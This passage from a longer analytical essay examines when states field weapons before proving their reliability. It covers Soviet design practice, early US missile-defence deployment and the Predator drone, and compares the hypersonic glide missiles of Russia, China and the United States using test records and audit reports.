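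When the Soviet navy fielded K-19, it was trying to catch up with the United States, which had led in nuclear propulsion since 1954 and already had Polaris missiles in service. K-19 is often used as an example of the dangers of fielding a technology early, but its reactor accident shows that following a rival quickly can be as dangerous as going first.

The K-19 accident is poor evidence that the Soviet government was indifferent to safety. The Soviet Navy had an urgent reason to send nuclear submarines to sea because the United States could already strike from underwater. After the accident, the navy replaced K-19's damaged reactor compartment and returned the submarine to service, which either an indifferent government or a worried one might have done. One accident also doesn't establish a failure rate, and the US Navy had losses too. Its nuclear attack submarine *Thresher* sank in April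 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

### The Pentagon's scorecards

Individual weapons cannot show whether the Soviet Union generally fielded technology sooner than its level of basic technology would suggest. In the 1980s the Pentagon regularly published comparisons of Soviet and American technology that seem relevant to this question, with one table for basic technologies and another for weapons in service.

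*East-West 'battle of the drawing boards'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported in 1986 that the Pentagon rated the United States ahead of the Soviet Union in 14 of 20 basic technologies and level in the other six. Two years later, *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a new Pentagon study rated the United States equal or superior in 25 of 31 major weapons systems. The Soviet Union therefore led in six weapons systems, although it led in none of the basic technologies. The newspaper did not list the six, but it named tanks, artillery, and defence against aircraft and missiles as fields in which the Soviets matched or led the West.

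The Department of Defense (1985) included an earlier version of both tables in its annual statement to Congress on research and procurement. It grouped the weapons as follows and gave an overall judgement for each group.

| Group | Systems rated | Overall judgement in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Intercontinental missiles, ballistic-missile submarines and their missiles, bombers, surface-to-air missiles, missile defence, anti-satellite weapons, cruise missiles | Roughly level |
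| Land | Surface-to-air missiles, tanks, artillery, infantry combat vehicles, anti-tank missiles, attack helicopters, chemical weapons, ballistic missiles | Roughly level |
| Air | Fighter and attack aircraft, air-to-air missiles, air-to-surface munitions, airlift aircraft | United States ahead |
| Naval | Attack submarines, torpedoes, sea-based aircraft, surface warships, cruise missiles, mines | United States ahead |
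| Command and intelligence | Communications, electronic countermeasures, early warning and surveillance | United States ahead |

These ratings measure quality and do not include fielding dates. A country may have the better tank because it fielded the same technology earlier, designed a better tank later, or cared more about tanks. According to the Pentagon's own notes, the ratings cover only the level of technology, not numbers, tactics or training. They reflect a consensus among specialists and could include systems up to a year away from service.

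The two tables also cover different things. The Pentagon chose the 20 technologies for their potential to change military capability over the following 10 to 20 years, so the list includes computers, microelectronics, signal processing and stealth. Tanks and artillery depended mostly on older technologies, in which the Soviet Union had long been strong. Soviet tanks could therefore match American ones even if both countries' industries took equally long to turn a new technology into a weapon.

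The ratings were not very stable either. The Department of Defense judged strategic forces roughly level in 1985, but a year later, according to The Christian Science Monitor, it rated the United States superior. Forces that take a decade to build rarely change that much in a year. *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US*, a CIA file from 1986, has a version of the technology list with 15 American leads instead of 14. The other five technologies were directed energy, power sources, fluid dynamics, conventional warheads, and nuclear warheads.

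The Pentagon also had money at stake. The Los Angeles Times noted that the Pentagon's annual report on Soviet forces came out while Congress was debating the defence budget, and critics told The Christian Science Monitor that officials were prone to alarmism when facing budget cuts. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of Defense, said that each edition highlighted a different Soviet challenge. *A Comparison of Deployed Technology*, in Air Force Magazine (1991), reproduces the Pentagon's ratings from September 1990, which still showed several trends moving in the Soviet Union's favour little more than a year before the country dissolved at the end of 1991.

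This bias makes the American leads in the tables more believable than the Soviet ones, because a department seeking funds had little reason to understate Soviet quality.

### How fast technology reached Soviet forces

A secret American intelligence estimate from 1983 comes closer to giving fielding dates. According to its summary in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), the analysts thought Soviet military technology was about five years behind the West's overall, although Soviet spending on military research and development had recently been about double America's. The Soviets led in chemical weapons and some directed-energy research, but were as much as 15 years behind in parts of computing.

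The analysts also estimated that Soviet computing was five to 15 years behind American computing, but that the Soviet Union moved computer technology into deployed systems an average of six years faster. If that average held across the whole field, the Soviets would have fielded a given level of computing one year before the Americans where the lag was five years, and nine years after them where it was 15. The analysts themselves said only that faster fielding partly offset the American lead.

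This is the closest the Cold War evidence comes to showing a slower developer regularly fielding weapons first, and it applies only where the Soviet lag was shortest. The summary does not include the analysts' method for reaching the six-year figure, and they admitted that they did not fully understand where the two countries stood.

In a panel discussion reported in *Red vs. Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988), a Senate committee staff member said that the Russians tended to field a technology about ten years after the Americans did. He gave no data, and other panellists thought the gap had narrowed. The Department of Defense estimated that a major new Soviet system took 8 to 15 years to develop, about the same as in the United States.

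The Soviet advantage seems to have come from upgrades. According to the National Intelligence Council, a new weapon took nine to 12 years from approval to first service, but replacing a few parts of an existing one took less than five. The Soviets fielded a new or modernised weapon in each category every five to ten years. The Americans preferred larger, less frequent changes, so a new American component could go unused for years until the next model.

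The estimate attributes Soviet speed to the way the government ran its programmes:

- A decision by the top leadership had the force of law across the economy, and combined what in Washington would have taken approvals from the Pentagon, the president and Congress.
- Developers fixed the critical technologies at the start of a project and kept to a strict schedule. This made success likely but left the finished weapon somewhat dated, so officials almost routinely approved an improved version.
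- The same teams usually stayed with a weapon from its first design through all later versions.

None of these practices requires loosening reliability standards. Fixing the technology early should make a weapon more predictable, since engineers are no longer adding untried parts while they test it. Brown also thought that the Soviets turned technology into weapons much faster, and credited fewer layers of management and more stable programmes.

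The Soviets also saved time by copying Western technology, which they bought legally or stole when they could not buy it. American officials told The Christian Science Monitor that this could cut two to five years from a weapon's development. A state that copies a working design also benefits from some of the work that made it reliable, so it can field the weapon early without accepting more failures. But it depends on a rival whose own technology has already advanced. The National Intelligence Council expected the practice to keep the Soviet Union behind in many key technologies.

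### Proven parts or tolerated failure

*The Process of Soviet Weapons Design* (Alexander, 1978), written at RAND, is the fullest account of how Soviet designers worked. Alexander found that designers of aircraft, tanks, ships and missiles all kept equipment simple, used the same parts in different weapons, changed little from one model to the next, and accepted limited performance.

The ZSU-23/4, a tracked anti-aircraft gun that appeared in the mid-1960s, shows how heavily Soviet designers could rely on existing components. It had the chassis of a light tank from the early 1950s, an engine derived from a tank diesel of the late 1930s, vacuum-tube electronics, and slightly modified guns from the Second World War. Alexander writes that little about it was new except its design as a system.

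He attributes these habits to military doctrine and the planned economy. The Soviet Union expected to fight with masses of conscripts, so its weapons had to be cheap and easy to operate. Suppliers were unreliable, so a designer who asked for a new component might not get it. An old component might not be ideal, but it was available and designers knew how it behaved.

Alexander's evidence mostly suggests that Soviet designers preferred proven components, rather than that they tolerated failure. American analysts compared a Soviet engine with an American one of similar age and performance, and found that the Soviet engine had about a tenth as many parts, operated under about half the stress, and needed one-twelfth as much maintenance per flight hour. The MiG-25 interceptor had rough welds, electronics based largely on vacuum tubes, and steel where an American designer would have used titanium.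 It was built for fast, high-altitude interception and did other things badly. But when a pilot defected to Japan with one in 1976, American specialists found it exceptionally easy to maintain, and Alexander attributes its high reliability to proven technology.

A weapon starts with a lower failure rate if it uses proven parts or has an easier task. A slow developer could therefore field an aircraft like the MiG-25 early without loosening its reliability requirement.

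Alexander had fragmentary evidence that Soviet forces also tested new equipment extensively. Factories built 25 each of an early swept-wing and an early delta-wing version of the MiG-21 fighter so that the air force could compare them. Regiments then received more of the chosen version for further trials. Western observers saw an early form of the T-72 tank in exercises in 1970, and the army tried several other versions over the next few years. Anyone who dated a weapon's fielding from its first sighting with a unit would have mistaken a trial version for the finished weapon and overstated the Soviet lead in fielding.

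The evidence that Soviet weapons were reliable is still thin. Alexander calls the engine an outstanding design that was not typical of Soviet engines, and the MiG-25 is only one aircraft. Simple parts can also be badly made. The National Intelligence Council reported that persistent weaknesses in Soviet production technology and test equipment reduced the reliability and availability of weapons in service. It also reported technical problems in producing the T-72, the MiG-31 interceptor, the Backfire bomber and the Typhoon submarine.

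Outsiders also tended to overrate Soviet equipment they had not examined. Alexander writes that Soviet weapons generally looked better from outside than under detailed analysis, which repeatedly surprised Western analysts. The Pentagon's 1980s ratings covered many weapons that Americans had never taken apart.

Soviet designers did take risks on some projects. The T-62 tank had a smooth-bore gun at least 20 years before any other country used one, but little else changed from the previous tank. The gun's high muzzle velocity allowed simpler aiming equipment. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles had no predecessors to build on, and political leaders had to push them through. Korolev powered the SS-6 with 20 small rocket motors because Soviet industry lacked the materials for a large one. The missile launched Sputnik, but Alexander says it was not entirely successful as a weapon.

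Missile defence is the best candidate for a Soviet system that entered service before it worked. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet missiles could hit a fly in outer space. Alexander writes that none of the three 1960s systems, known in the West as Griffon, the SA-5 and Galosh, was fully effective against ballistic missiles. By 1967 an air-defence general was saying that the time was not right to continue deployment and that much more research was needed.

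It is unclear why the Soviet government deployed the system so early. It may have accepted a poor defence because it feared American missiles, wanted the prestige, or believed its own engineers. The general's call for a pause suggests that failure mattered to the people who would have to use the system. When the Pentagon counted missile defence among Soviet strengths in 1988, the United States had none in service.

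## American missile defence and the Predator drone

In 1988 the United States had no defence in service against long-range missiles. By the end of 2004 it had eight interceptor missiles in silos in Alaska and California, though none of that type had flown against a target. The United States led in most military technology, yet it deployed the interceptors before it had evidence that they worked. It also used the Predator drone in war despite poor test results, but for a different reason.

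### The order to deploy

The interceptors belong to the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD), which is meant to destroy a small number of long-range missiles as they coast through space. In August 2000, after two of the first three interception attempts had failed, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) concluded that test results supported further development but not deployment. President Bill Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, according to *Missile Defense* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

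On 16 December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of missile defences to begin in 2004 (White House, *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense*, 2002). In the directive, he argued that the leaders of states such as North Korea were often more willing to take risks than Soviet leaders had been, and might threaten a few American cities to stop the United States from helping its allies. The next day, he publicly called the first defences "modest" and a starting point for better ones (White House, *President Announces Progress in Missile Defense Capabilities*, 2002). He had promised faster deployment during his election campaign (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Until December 2002, his government had announced only a test site with five interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska.

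A change in the programme's rules made the date easier to meet. In January 2002 the Secretary of Defense had turned missile defence into a broad research effort under the Missile Defense Agency, without formal operational requirements, so the system had no firm reliability standard to meet before deployment. American law requires operational testing before full-rate production. The agency was not seeking full-rate production, so it dropped the operational tests in the earlier plan. It also cut the flight tests planned up to the end of fiscal year 2005 from 19 to 12.

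### How an interception works

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) sets out the steps of an interception:

1. Satellites detect the launch and alert commanders.
2. Radars track the missile and, if they can, tell the warhead from decoys and debris.
3. Crews launch an interceptor, a rocket that flies towards the predicted meeting point and releases a "kill vehicle" about a metre and a half long.
4. The kill vehicle finds the warhead with its own sensors, steers with small thrusters and destroys it by collision. The two approach each other at about 10 kilometres a second.

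Every step of an interception has to work, so analysts estimate each step's chance of success and multiply those chances together. If an interception had six steps and each worked 90 per cent of the time, it would succeed only 53 per cent of the time.

The programme had attempted eight interceptions between 1999 and 2002, and at least three had failed. Even the successes had left much untested:

- **Radar.** Cobra Dane, the Alaskan radar that would guide the first interceptors, had never done this job in a flight test. Neither it nor the upgraded radar in California could reliably pick out a warhead among realistic decoys, so the final choice fell to the kill vehicle.
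- **Rocket.** All eight attempts had used a substitute rocket with a shorter range.
- **Target.** The mock warhead had carried a radio transponder, because no ground radar at the test range was accurate enough to guide the interceptor.
- **Conditions.** Testers had followed a script and flown every test through the same corridor at relatively low speeds. In December 2002, the month of Bush's order, they tried an interception at night, but the kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket.

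The Missile Defense Agency predicted from simulations that the system would give some protection against an attack from Northeast Asia. DOT&E made its own estimate from past data and recent tests, and concluded that the data were too limited for a definite answer. DOT&E officials told GAO that the agency's models represented the system under construction well but could not predict how it would perform.

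### Interceptors before tests

The president's deadline also led the Missile Defense Agency to start joining the system's parts together before most of the critical technologies were proven. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) found that only two of the ten had worked as expected in an operational environment by August 2003.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2004, the programme carried out only two of its six planned flight tests, and both tested rockets without trying to hit a target. The agency still placed five interceptors in silos at Fort Greely by the end of that month. In December, with eight interceptors in the silos, it attempted the first test of one like them, but the test interceptor failed to leave the ground.

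GAO praised the agency for postponing tests until the equipment was ready, but noted that it had not applied the same rule to deployment. Unlike the states in the earlier model, the programme fielded its system on a chosen date, regardless of its failure rate.

To be fully fielded, an interceptor in a silo also needs a unit that can use it. The military had expected to put the system on alert by the end of September 2004 but had not done so by March 2005. Officers at US Strategic Command told GAO that crews needed more training and practice, and that the command could still advise against declaring the system operational if it wanted more tests.

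### The test record

The March 2007 edition of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* counted an interceptor's 2006 hit on a target as the first successful interception since 2002. GAO later left the hit out of its tally because the Missile Defense Agency had planned the test only to collect data and DOT&E judged that the hit would not have destroyed the warhead.

Two clearer successes followed, in September 2007 and December 2008. In the second, however, the target failed to release its decoys, according to a test history by the specialist website Mostly Missile Defense (2013).

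By then the agency was deploying a newer kill vehicle, the CE-II, which had never flown. Mostly Missile Defense's *The Real Reasons for the GMD Testing Delays and Problems* (2013) dates its first deployment to October 2008, 15 months before its first test. That test, in January 2010, failed when a thruster malfunctioned because workers had left out a lockwire, a small part that holds a component in place. The main sea-based radar also failed because unburned fuel from the target's rocket confused it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016).

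The agency kept delivering CE-II interceptors until a second one missed in a test in December 2010, this time because of a design flaw that made the kill vehicle sensitive to vibration. Ten were already in silos by then. The next test, of the older CE-I, also failed.

The following three tests all succeeded. In the last, in March 2019, crews fired two interceptors at one target with decoys. The first destroyed the mock warhead and the second hit one of the remaining objects, as planned. In its 2020 review, GAO's *Missile Defense* gives this record for interceptors in their deployed form from 2007 to March 2019:

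| Kill vehicle | Intercept tests | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-I | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| CE-II | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| CE-II Block I | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Five hits in eight tests is a success rate of 63 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 91 per cent, and that calculation treats three different designs as one weapon. The programme has averaged less than one test a year, so the 29 straight hits needed to show 90 per cent reliability would take decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that each test costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that simulations cannot reveal faults nobody has thought of, such as the sensitivity to vibration.

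The military plans to make up for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each missile. If each interceptor hit 63 per cent of the time and their failures were unrelated, firing four would stop a single warhead 98 per cent of the time. But failures often have a shared cause. Four CE-II interceptors fired in 2010 would all have had the same vibration problem, and a decoy that fooled one kill vehicle could fool the rest.

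### What the repairs cost

The CE-II is the clearest example of the price of deploying first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that it worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. GAO puts the cost of correcting the design flaw in interceptors already deployed at $186 million. The increase in testing costs and the correction together added roughly $950 million to the planned cost.

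The agency then spent $1.21 billion on a redesigned kill vehicle to replace the existing one, before the Pentagon cancelled the project in August 2019. The 2002 decision was only partly to blame for this loss. It happened mainly because designers later used commercial parts, as well as components from a naval interceptor, despite repeated expert warnings. But the agency had again planned to start production before an intercept test.

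The agency has since adopted a stricter rule. For the Next Generation Interceptor, it first proposed starting production after one successful flight without an interception. After consulting DOT&E's staff, it agreed to wait for two successful interceptions. Lockheed Martin (2026), the manufacturer, expects the interceptor to be ready for fielding by 2030. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that problems with the interceptor's motor caused an 18-month delay.

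### Was it right to deploy early?

Supporters of early deployment argued that a partial defence was better than none. If an interceptor misses, the warhead lands where it would have landed anyway. A failure therefore adds little harm compared with having no defence, so a high failure rate is acceptable. An enemy unsure whether its missiles will get through may also be less inclined to threaten with them, as Bush argued.

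They also argued that deployment would help testing. The Missile Defense Agency told Congress that the system could begin defensive operations while also being used for more realistic tests, according to testimony reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group.

Critics replied that the system was not yet worth deploying. In July 2004 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* argued that it would have "no demonstrated defensive capability" and that Congress should require realistic tests first. On this view, meeting a fixed date would mean installing interceptors before their faults were known, which would make those faults expensive to fix.

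The record supports the critics on testing. The new sites allowed tests over more varied routes, but the Arms Control Association reported that the agency had no plans to launch test interceptors from Fort Greely, where most of the deployed interceptors stood. Early plans had projected up to four flight tests a year. Deployment also competed with testing for the same scarce interceptors, and in 2020 GAO found that too few spares remained for the tests that military users wanted, which still included an interception at night.

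The argument for a partial defence is harder to judge. If the agency had applied its later rule of two successful interceptions to the first interceptors, it could not have started producing them until December 2008. Waiting would have left the country without even a doubtful defence for at least four years. Whether having one during those years was worth the money depends on how likely a North Korean attack or threat was, which flight tests cannot measure. But this argument does not justify deploying the CE-II when the agency did, because CE-I interceptors were already in service and the agency could have tested the new model first without leaving the country undefended.

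The government's motives were also mixed. It named a specific threat, kept the system off alert at first and paid for repairs, as a government in urgent need would. But it cut the test programme and kept deploying the CE-II after the first miss, which is harder to explain by urgency alone.

### The Predator

The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven reconnaissance drone that first flew in 1994. It was built to send live video, and the Air Force later armed it with missiles designed for helicopters. As early as fiscal year 1998, DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* described it as "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, at less than $3.5 million an aircraft.

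In September 2001 DOT&E judged the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable". It criticised the drone's poor accuracy in locating targets, among other faults, according to *Drone, Inc*, a report by the campaign group CorpWatch. Thomas Christie, the head of the office, found that many well-known flaws remained and that users had learned to work around them, for instance by flying the aircraft only in perfect weather, the news site AccessWDUN reported.

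When this verdict became public, American forces were already using the Predator in Afghanistan. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the Air Force's testers disagreed with DOT&E and considered the drone troubled but good enough. The two offices may have disagreed less about how well the aircraft performed than about how good it had to be, since a drone that flies only in clear weather is a poor general-purpose reconnaissance aircraft but still very useful on clear days.

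The Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators since the programme began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. Without the number of hours flown, this figure cannot show whether the drone crashed more often than other aircraft. An Air Force official told the magazine that most of the losses were over enemy territory. The Predator could fly at 25,000 feet, above many air defences, but its pictures from that height could be poor. Crews sometimes flew it as low as 10,000 feet, where it was an easy target. Some of the losses may therefore have resulted from decisions to risk the aircraft for better pictures rather than from mechanical faults.

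Commanders could make that trade because the Predator had no crew on board. When a crewed aircraft goes down over enemy territory, the crew may die or be captured, and others may risk their lives to rescue them. When a Predator went down, the military lost money and a view of the ground. At the 1998 price, all 20 together cost at most $70 million, less than one GMD flight test. Removing the crew reduces the loss from a failure, which is D in the earlier model.

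A drone's failures can be serious even though no pilot is aboard. An error in locating a target gives a reconnaissance drone's operators a misleading picture, but the same error in an armed drone may kill the wrong people. Arming the Predator therefore made one of the faults that DOT&E had found more serious, although the cost of losing the aircraft barely changed.

### One country, several standards

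The government used or deployed both systems despite unfavourable advice from DOT&E. It could tolerate Predator losses because each drone cost little. A warhead that GMD missed could destroy a city, but the government accepted the system's uncertain performance because it feared an attack and had no other defence against long-range missiles. Such decisions were common. DOT&E reported that seven of the 14 systems it assessed for Congress in fiscal year 2004 were not operationally suitable, and warned that more unsuitable systems were going to the forces.

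The model of States A and B is therefore too simple in giving each state a single reliability requirement. The United States applied different standards to a drone and to an interceptor, and later tightened its standard for interceptors. A slower rival that hopes to field a weapon first cannot assume that the United States will wait for strong test results, because it may deploy without them when failures would have minor consequences or when it believes it has no alternative.

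## Hypersonic missiles in Russia, China and the United States

The United States deployed missile interceptors before it had shown that they worked, but it was slower with hypersonic missiles. Russia and China had probably put theirs into service by early 2024, while the US Army did not claim a complete battery until November 2026. The American delays came largely from failed tests and production problems, and Russia may have set itself an easier task, so the gap may not be due to greater American caution.

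### How a glider flies

A hypersonic weapon flies at least five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or roughly a mile a second, and can manoeuvre on the way to its target. Sayler (2024), in the Congressional Research Service report *Hypersonic Weapons*, describes two main types. Hypersonic cruise missiles use air-breathing engines, while glide vehicles are launched by rocket and coast to the target. According to GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), the rocket carries the glider to the edge of space and releases it. The glider then uses lift to steer and extend its range.

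Long-range ballistic missiles are just as fast, but they follow a more predictable arc. A glider flies lower and can turn, so ground radar detects it late and defenders may have time for only one attempt to shoot it down. Its target is also harder to predict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Heat makes it difficult for operators to predict how a hypersonic glider will fly. A glider spends much longer in the atmosphere than a ballistic warhead, which meets thick air only near the end of its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office study that put the sustained temperatures at up to 3,000°F (about 1,650°C). Engineers need many flight tests to learn how to protect the electronics, how the materials hold up and how air flows around the glider at such temperatures.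 These problems affect each other, because uneven wear on the surface changes the glider's shape and therefore how it flies.

Guidance has to be very precise at these speeds. At Mach 5 a glider covers about 17 metres in a hundredth of a second. An uncorrected heading error of a tenth of a degree would put it 1.7 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres. The glider can correct such errors in flight, but every turn slows it and puts more stress on the structure. Because a glider can take many different paths, a successful flight along one is limited evidence that it would succeed on the others.

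### The order of fielding

The United States has pursued hypersonic missiles since the early 2000s. In February 2024 Sayler wrote that Russia and China had both "likely fielded operational hypersonic glide vehicles". Russia's glider is the Avangard, and China's best-known glide missile is the DF-17. Her statement is a judgement based on public reporting and does not include the date either weapon entered service.

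The American weapon is the Army's Dark Eagle, which has a reported range of 1,725 miles (about 2,800 kilometres). The Navy is developing the same missile for ships and submarines under the name Conventional Prompt Strike.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | An Army unit receives Dark Eagle launchers but no live missiles | Army account |
| Autumn 2023 | The Army misses its target for fielding the first battery | Confirmed by congressional researchers and auditors |
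| By February 2024 | Russia and China have probably fielded gliders | Congressional researchers' judgement from public reporting |
| December 2024 | Dark Eagle completes its first full flight from the Army's own launcher | Confirmed by the Pentagon's test office |
| September 2025 | The Army misses a revised target | Press reports |
| November 2026 | The Army says the first battery is "fully fielded" | Army claim |
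| January to March 2027 | The test office expects enough data for a full evaluation | Forecast |

If the 2024 judgement and the Army's claim are right, Russia and China fielded hypersonic missiles at least two years and nine months before the United States. The lead is probably longer, since their weapons may have been in service for years before Sayler wrote.

Dark Eagle also shows how easily an army can appear to have fielded a weapon. In 2021 the unit in Washington state had everything but live missiles (University of Arizona, 2025). In December 2025 the Army activated the battery before its missiles were ready, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army misses deadline for Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon*. Neither event counts as fielding, because the soldiers could not fire the weapon.

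Even the latest date is uncertain. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, declared the battery ready in an interview on 19 November 2026 but would not say when or where it was completed, according to UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready*. A month earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the battery was not fully fielded and that the Army still had training and maintenance to do. Lozano did not directly dispute the report and said that the situation changed quickly. In March he had said that the battery was "within a few weeks" of being fully equipped, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026).

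### What held up the American missile

The Army had planned to conduct three flight tests before fielding the first battery in 2023. In October 2021 the booster rocket failed, so the glider could not separate. A test of the whole missile in June 2022 also failed, and the Army then called off several attempts in 2023. Doug Bush, the Army's head of procurement, defended the delay, saying of the problems, "It's actually good we're finding these" (Judson, 2023, *US Army’s Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year’s end*).

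The missile completed its first successful full flight in 2024, traveling more than 2,000 miles from a stand in Hawaii to a range in the Marshall Islands. Tests from the Army's launcher in December 2024 and with the Navy's launch method in 2025 also succeeded. The Pentagon announced another successful launch from Florida in March 2026.

These accounts describe six flights, excluding cancelled attempts, of which four succeeded and two failed. The success rate is 67 per cent, but with so few flights the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 22 to 96 per cent. The last four flights all succeeded, which may reflect repairs to the early faults. Even considered alone, those four successes show only that reliability is at least 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

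The same calculation is not possible for Russia or China. Sayler reports that both have carried out "numerous successful tests" of gliders, but a failure rate also requires a count of the failures. A government that tests often may also have many failures, and it has more reason to announce its successes.

The Army and Navy stopped producing the missile until a full test had succeeded. This was a stricter policy than that of the Missile Defense Agency, which kept delivering CE-II kill vehicles after the first miss. The pause kept the services from stockpiling missiles with known faults, but it also created a production bottleneck that outlasted the testing problem. Lockheed Martin can build six or seven missiles a year against a goal of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). At that rate, the eight missiles for one Army battery take more than a year to build, and the Navy needs missiles from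 the same production line.

The model of States A and B leaves out production. A state may have a missile that meets its requirement but be unable to build enough of them. Poor manufacturing can also make a weapon less predictable. GAO found missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards for Dark Eagle's production. If workers build each missile slightly differently, one missile's successful flight is weaker evidence of how the others will perform.

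The US Army declared the battery ready before it had proof that the weapon would work in combat. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* says that there was too little data to judge whether the weapon was effective, suitable for use by troops or able to survive enemy attacks. The office expected enough data only after operational tests ended in early 2027, several months after the Army's declaration. The Navy's tests in fiscal year 2024 had not used realistic targets, so they gave no direct evidence of the damage the weapon would do. The Army had not yet assessed how jamming and cyberattacks would affect the system.

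DOT&E warned that uncertainty about the damage each missile would do could lead commanders to use too many. If they fired two at each target, a battery with eight missiles could attack four targets instead of eight. Each missile costs nearly $50 million, so the shortage would be hard to fix. The 29 failure-free trials needed to show 90 per cent reliability would use about $1.45 billion worth of missiles, or more than four years of current production.

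In practice, therefore, the Army seems to have required the whole missile to complete a few test flights. This standard is too low for American caution to explain a three-year delay. A state with a much looser requirement would also have had trouble fielding a missile that failed its first two full test flights.

### The easier task of a nuclear warhead

A nuclear warhead destroys a large area, so a missile carrying one can miss by much more than a conventional one and still destroy its target. Sayler argues that American hypersonic weapons will probably need greater accuracy than the nuclear-armed Russian and Chinese ones and will be harder to develop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) repeated in May that the United States, unlike Russia and China, is not known to be developing gliders for nuclear warheads.

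A standard formula shows how large the difference can be. Engineers often describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the missiles land. If misses scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance R is

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

Suppose a nuclear warhead destroys its target from up to 1,000 metres away and a conventional one from up to 10 metres. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the nuclear missile needs a CEP of about 550 metres and the conventional missile about 5.5 metres. A missile with a CEP of 100 metres would almost always succeed with the nuclear warhead and would fail more than 99 times in 100 with the conventional one.

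Russia could therefore have fielded the Avangard years before an equally accurate conventional missile was ready, even if it required the same success rate as the United States.

A nuclear warhead's power compensates only for poor aim. If heat destroys one glider in five before it reaches the target, the missile fails 20 per cent of the time however powerful its warhead is. A missile that flies far off course is also more dangerous with a nuclear warhead, since it could destroy something its owner never meant to attack. Unless Russia was willing to accept frequent failures, it would still need a glider that survived the flight and went roughly where it was sent.

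Russia may also accept more failures because the Avangard is a deterrent that it hopes never to fire. Its requirement would then be looser because of the weapon's role rather than indifference to harm.

The Congressional Research Service bases its argument on the weapons' intended uses, not on measurements of their accuracy. The argument convincingly explains why the American task is harder, but it does not show how much of the delay came from that difficulty. The known American failures also involved the booster and the missile as a whole, and these problems would have stopped a nuclear version too.

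### Whether the DF-17 fits

The argument is weaker for China, because the DF-17 can carry a conventional warhead. A conventionally armed DF-17 that missed by a few hundred metres could fail to destroy its target, just as Dark Eagle would. If China fielded the DF-17 mainly as a conventional weapon, the lower accuracy a nuclear warhead requires cannot explain why China was ahead.

China may still have had an easier task if it chose larger targets. A missile needs a CEP of about 110 metres to have a 90 per cent chance of landing within 200 metres of the centre of an air base. To have the same chance of landing within 10 metres of a single launcher, it must be 20 times more accurate. American officers want hypersonic missiles partly to hit small, moving targets such as missile launchers on trucks. Hitting these also requires up-to-date information on their location.

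The United States had also made its task harder by first seeking longer-range gliders that could reach deep into an enemy's territory, and only later putting more money into shorter-range ones for regional wars. Work on the longer-range gliders probably helped with the shorter-range ones, but a state that aimed for regional range from the beginning could have built a usable weapon sooner.

Without knowing the DF-17's accuracy, range in service and intended targets, outsiders cannot tell whether China accepted a less reliable missile, chose easier targets or was better at building gliders.

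### Money and priority

The last possibility is worth considering because the United States was not clearly ahead in this technology. It started early, but Sayler notes that its funding was once relatively restrained. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that the United States had no systems that could threaten China and Russia in a corresponding way. Bazilian and Amoah (2026), in *The Industrial Race Behind Hypersonic Weapons*, write that China spent years building up the industry and research behind its weapons. If China developed gliders faster, risk is not needed to explain why it fielded them first.

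American spending rose after the Russian and Chinese advances. The Pentagon requested $3.8 billion for hypersonic research in fiscal year 2022 and $4.7 billion in 2023. According to Legis1, its request fell from $6.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 to $3.9 billion in 2026. These requests may not all cover the same programmes, but they show that large sums did not quickly produce a weapon. GAO puts planned spending on the shared Army and Navy missile and its launch platforms at at least $50 billion. Between 2020 and 2024, the Navy's estimate of its own lifetime costs rose from $31 billion to $41 billion, although the planned number of missiles fell from 262 to 224.

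The Pentagon was also unsure how much it wanted the missiles. As late as February 2024 it had no formal long-term programme to buy any hypersonic weapon and was building prototypes to help it decide. Critics argued that the weapons lacked a defined mission and added little to American military power. Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* points out that the Army's missile would take on a role that Air Force bombers and Navy ships already performed.

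Russia and China may have expected a larger benefit from gliders because they worry more about American missile defences, which a manoeuvring glider could avoid. A larger benefit would have justified fielding them with a higher failure rate.

American urgency seems to have grown by 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (April 2026) reports that US officers asked to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran. At that point the test office still had too little data to judge whether the weapon was effective.

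### Russian missiles in combat

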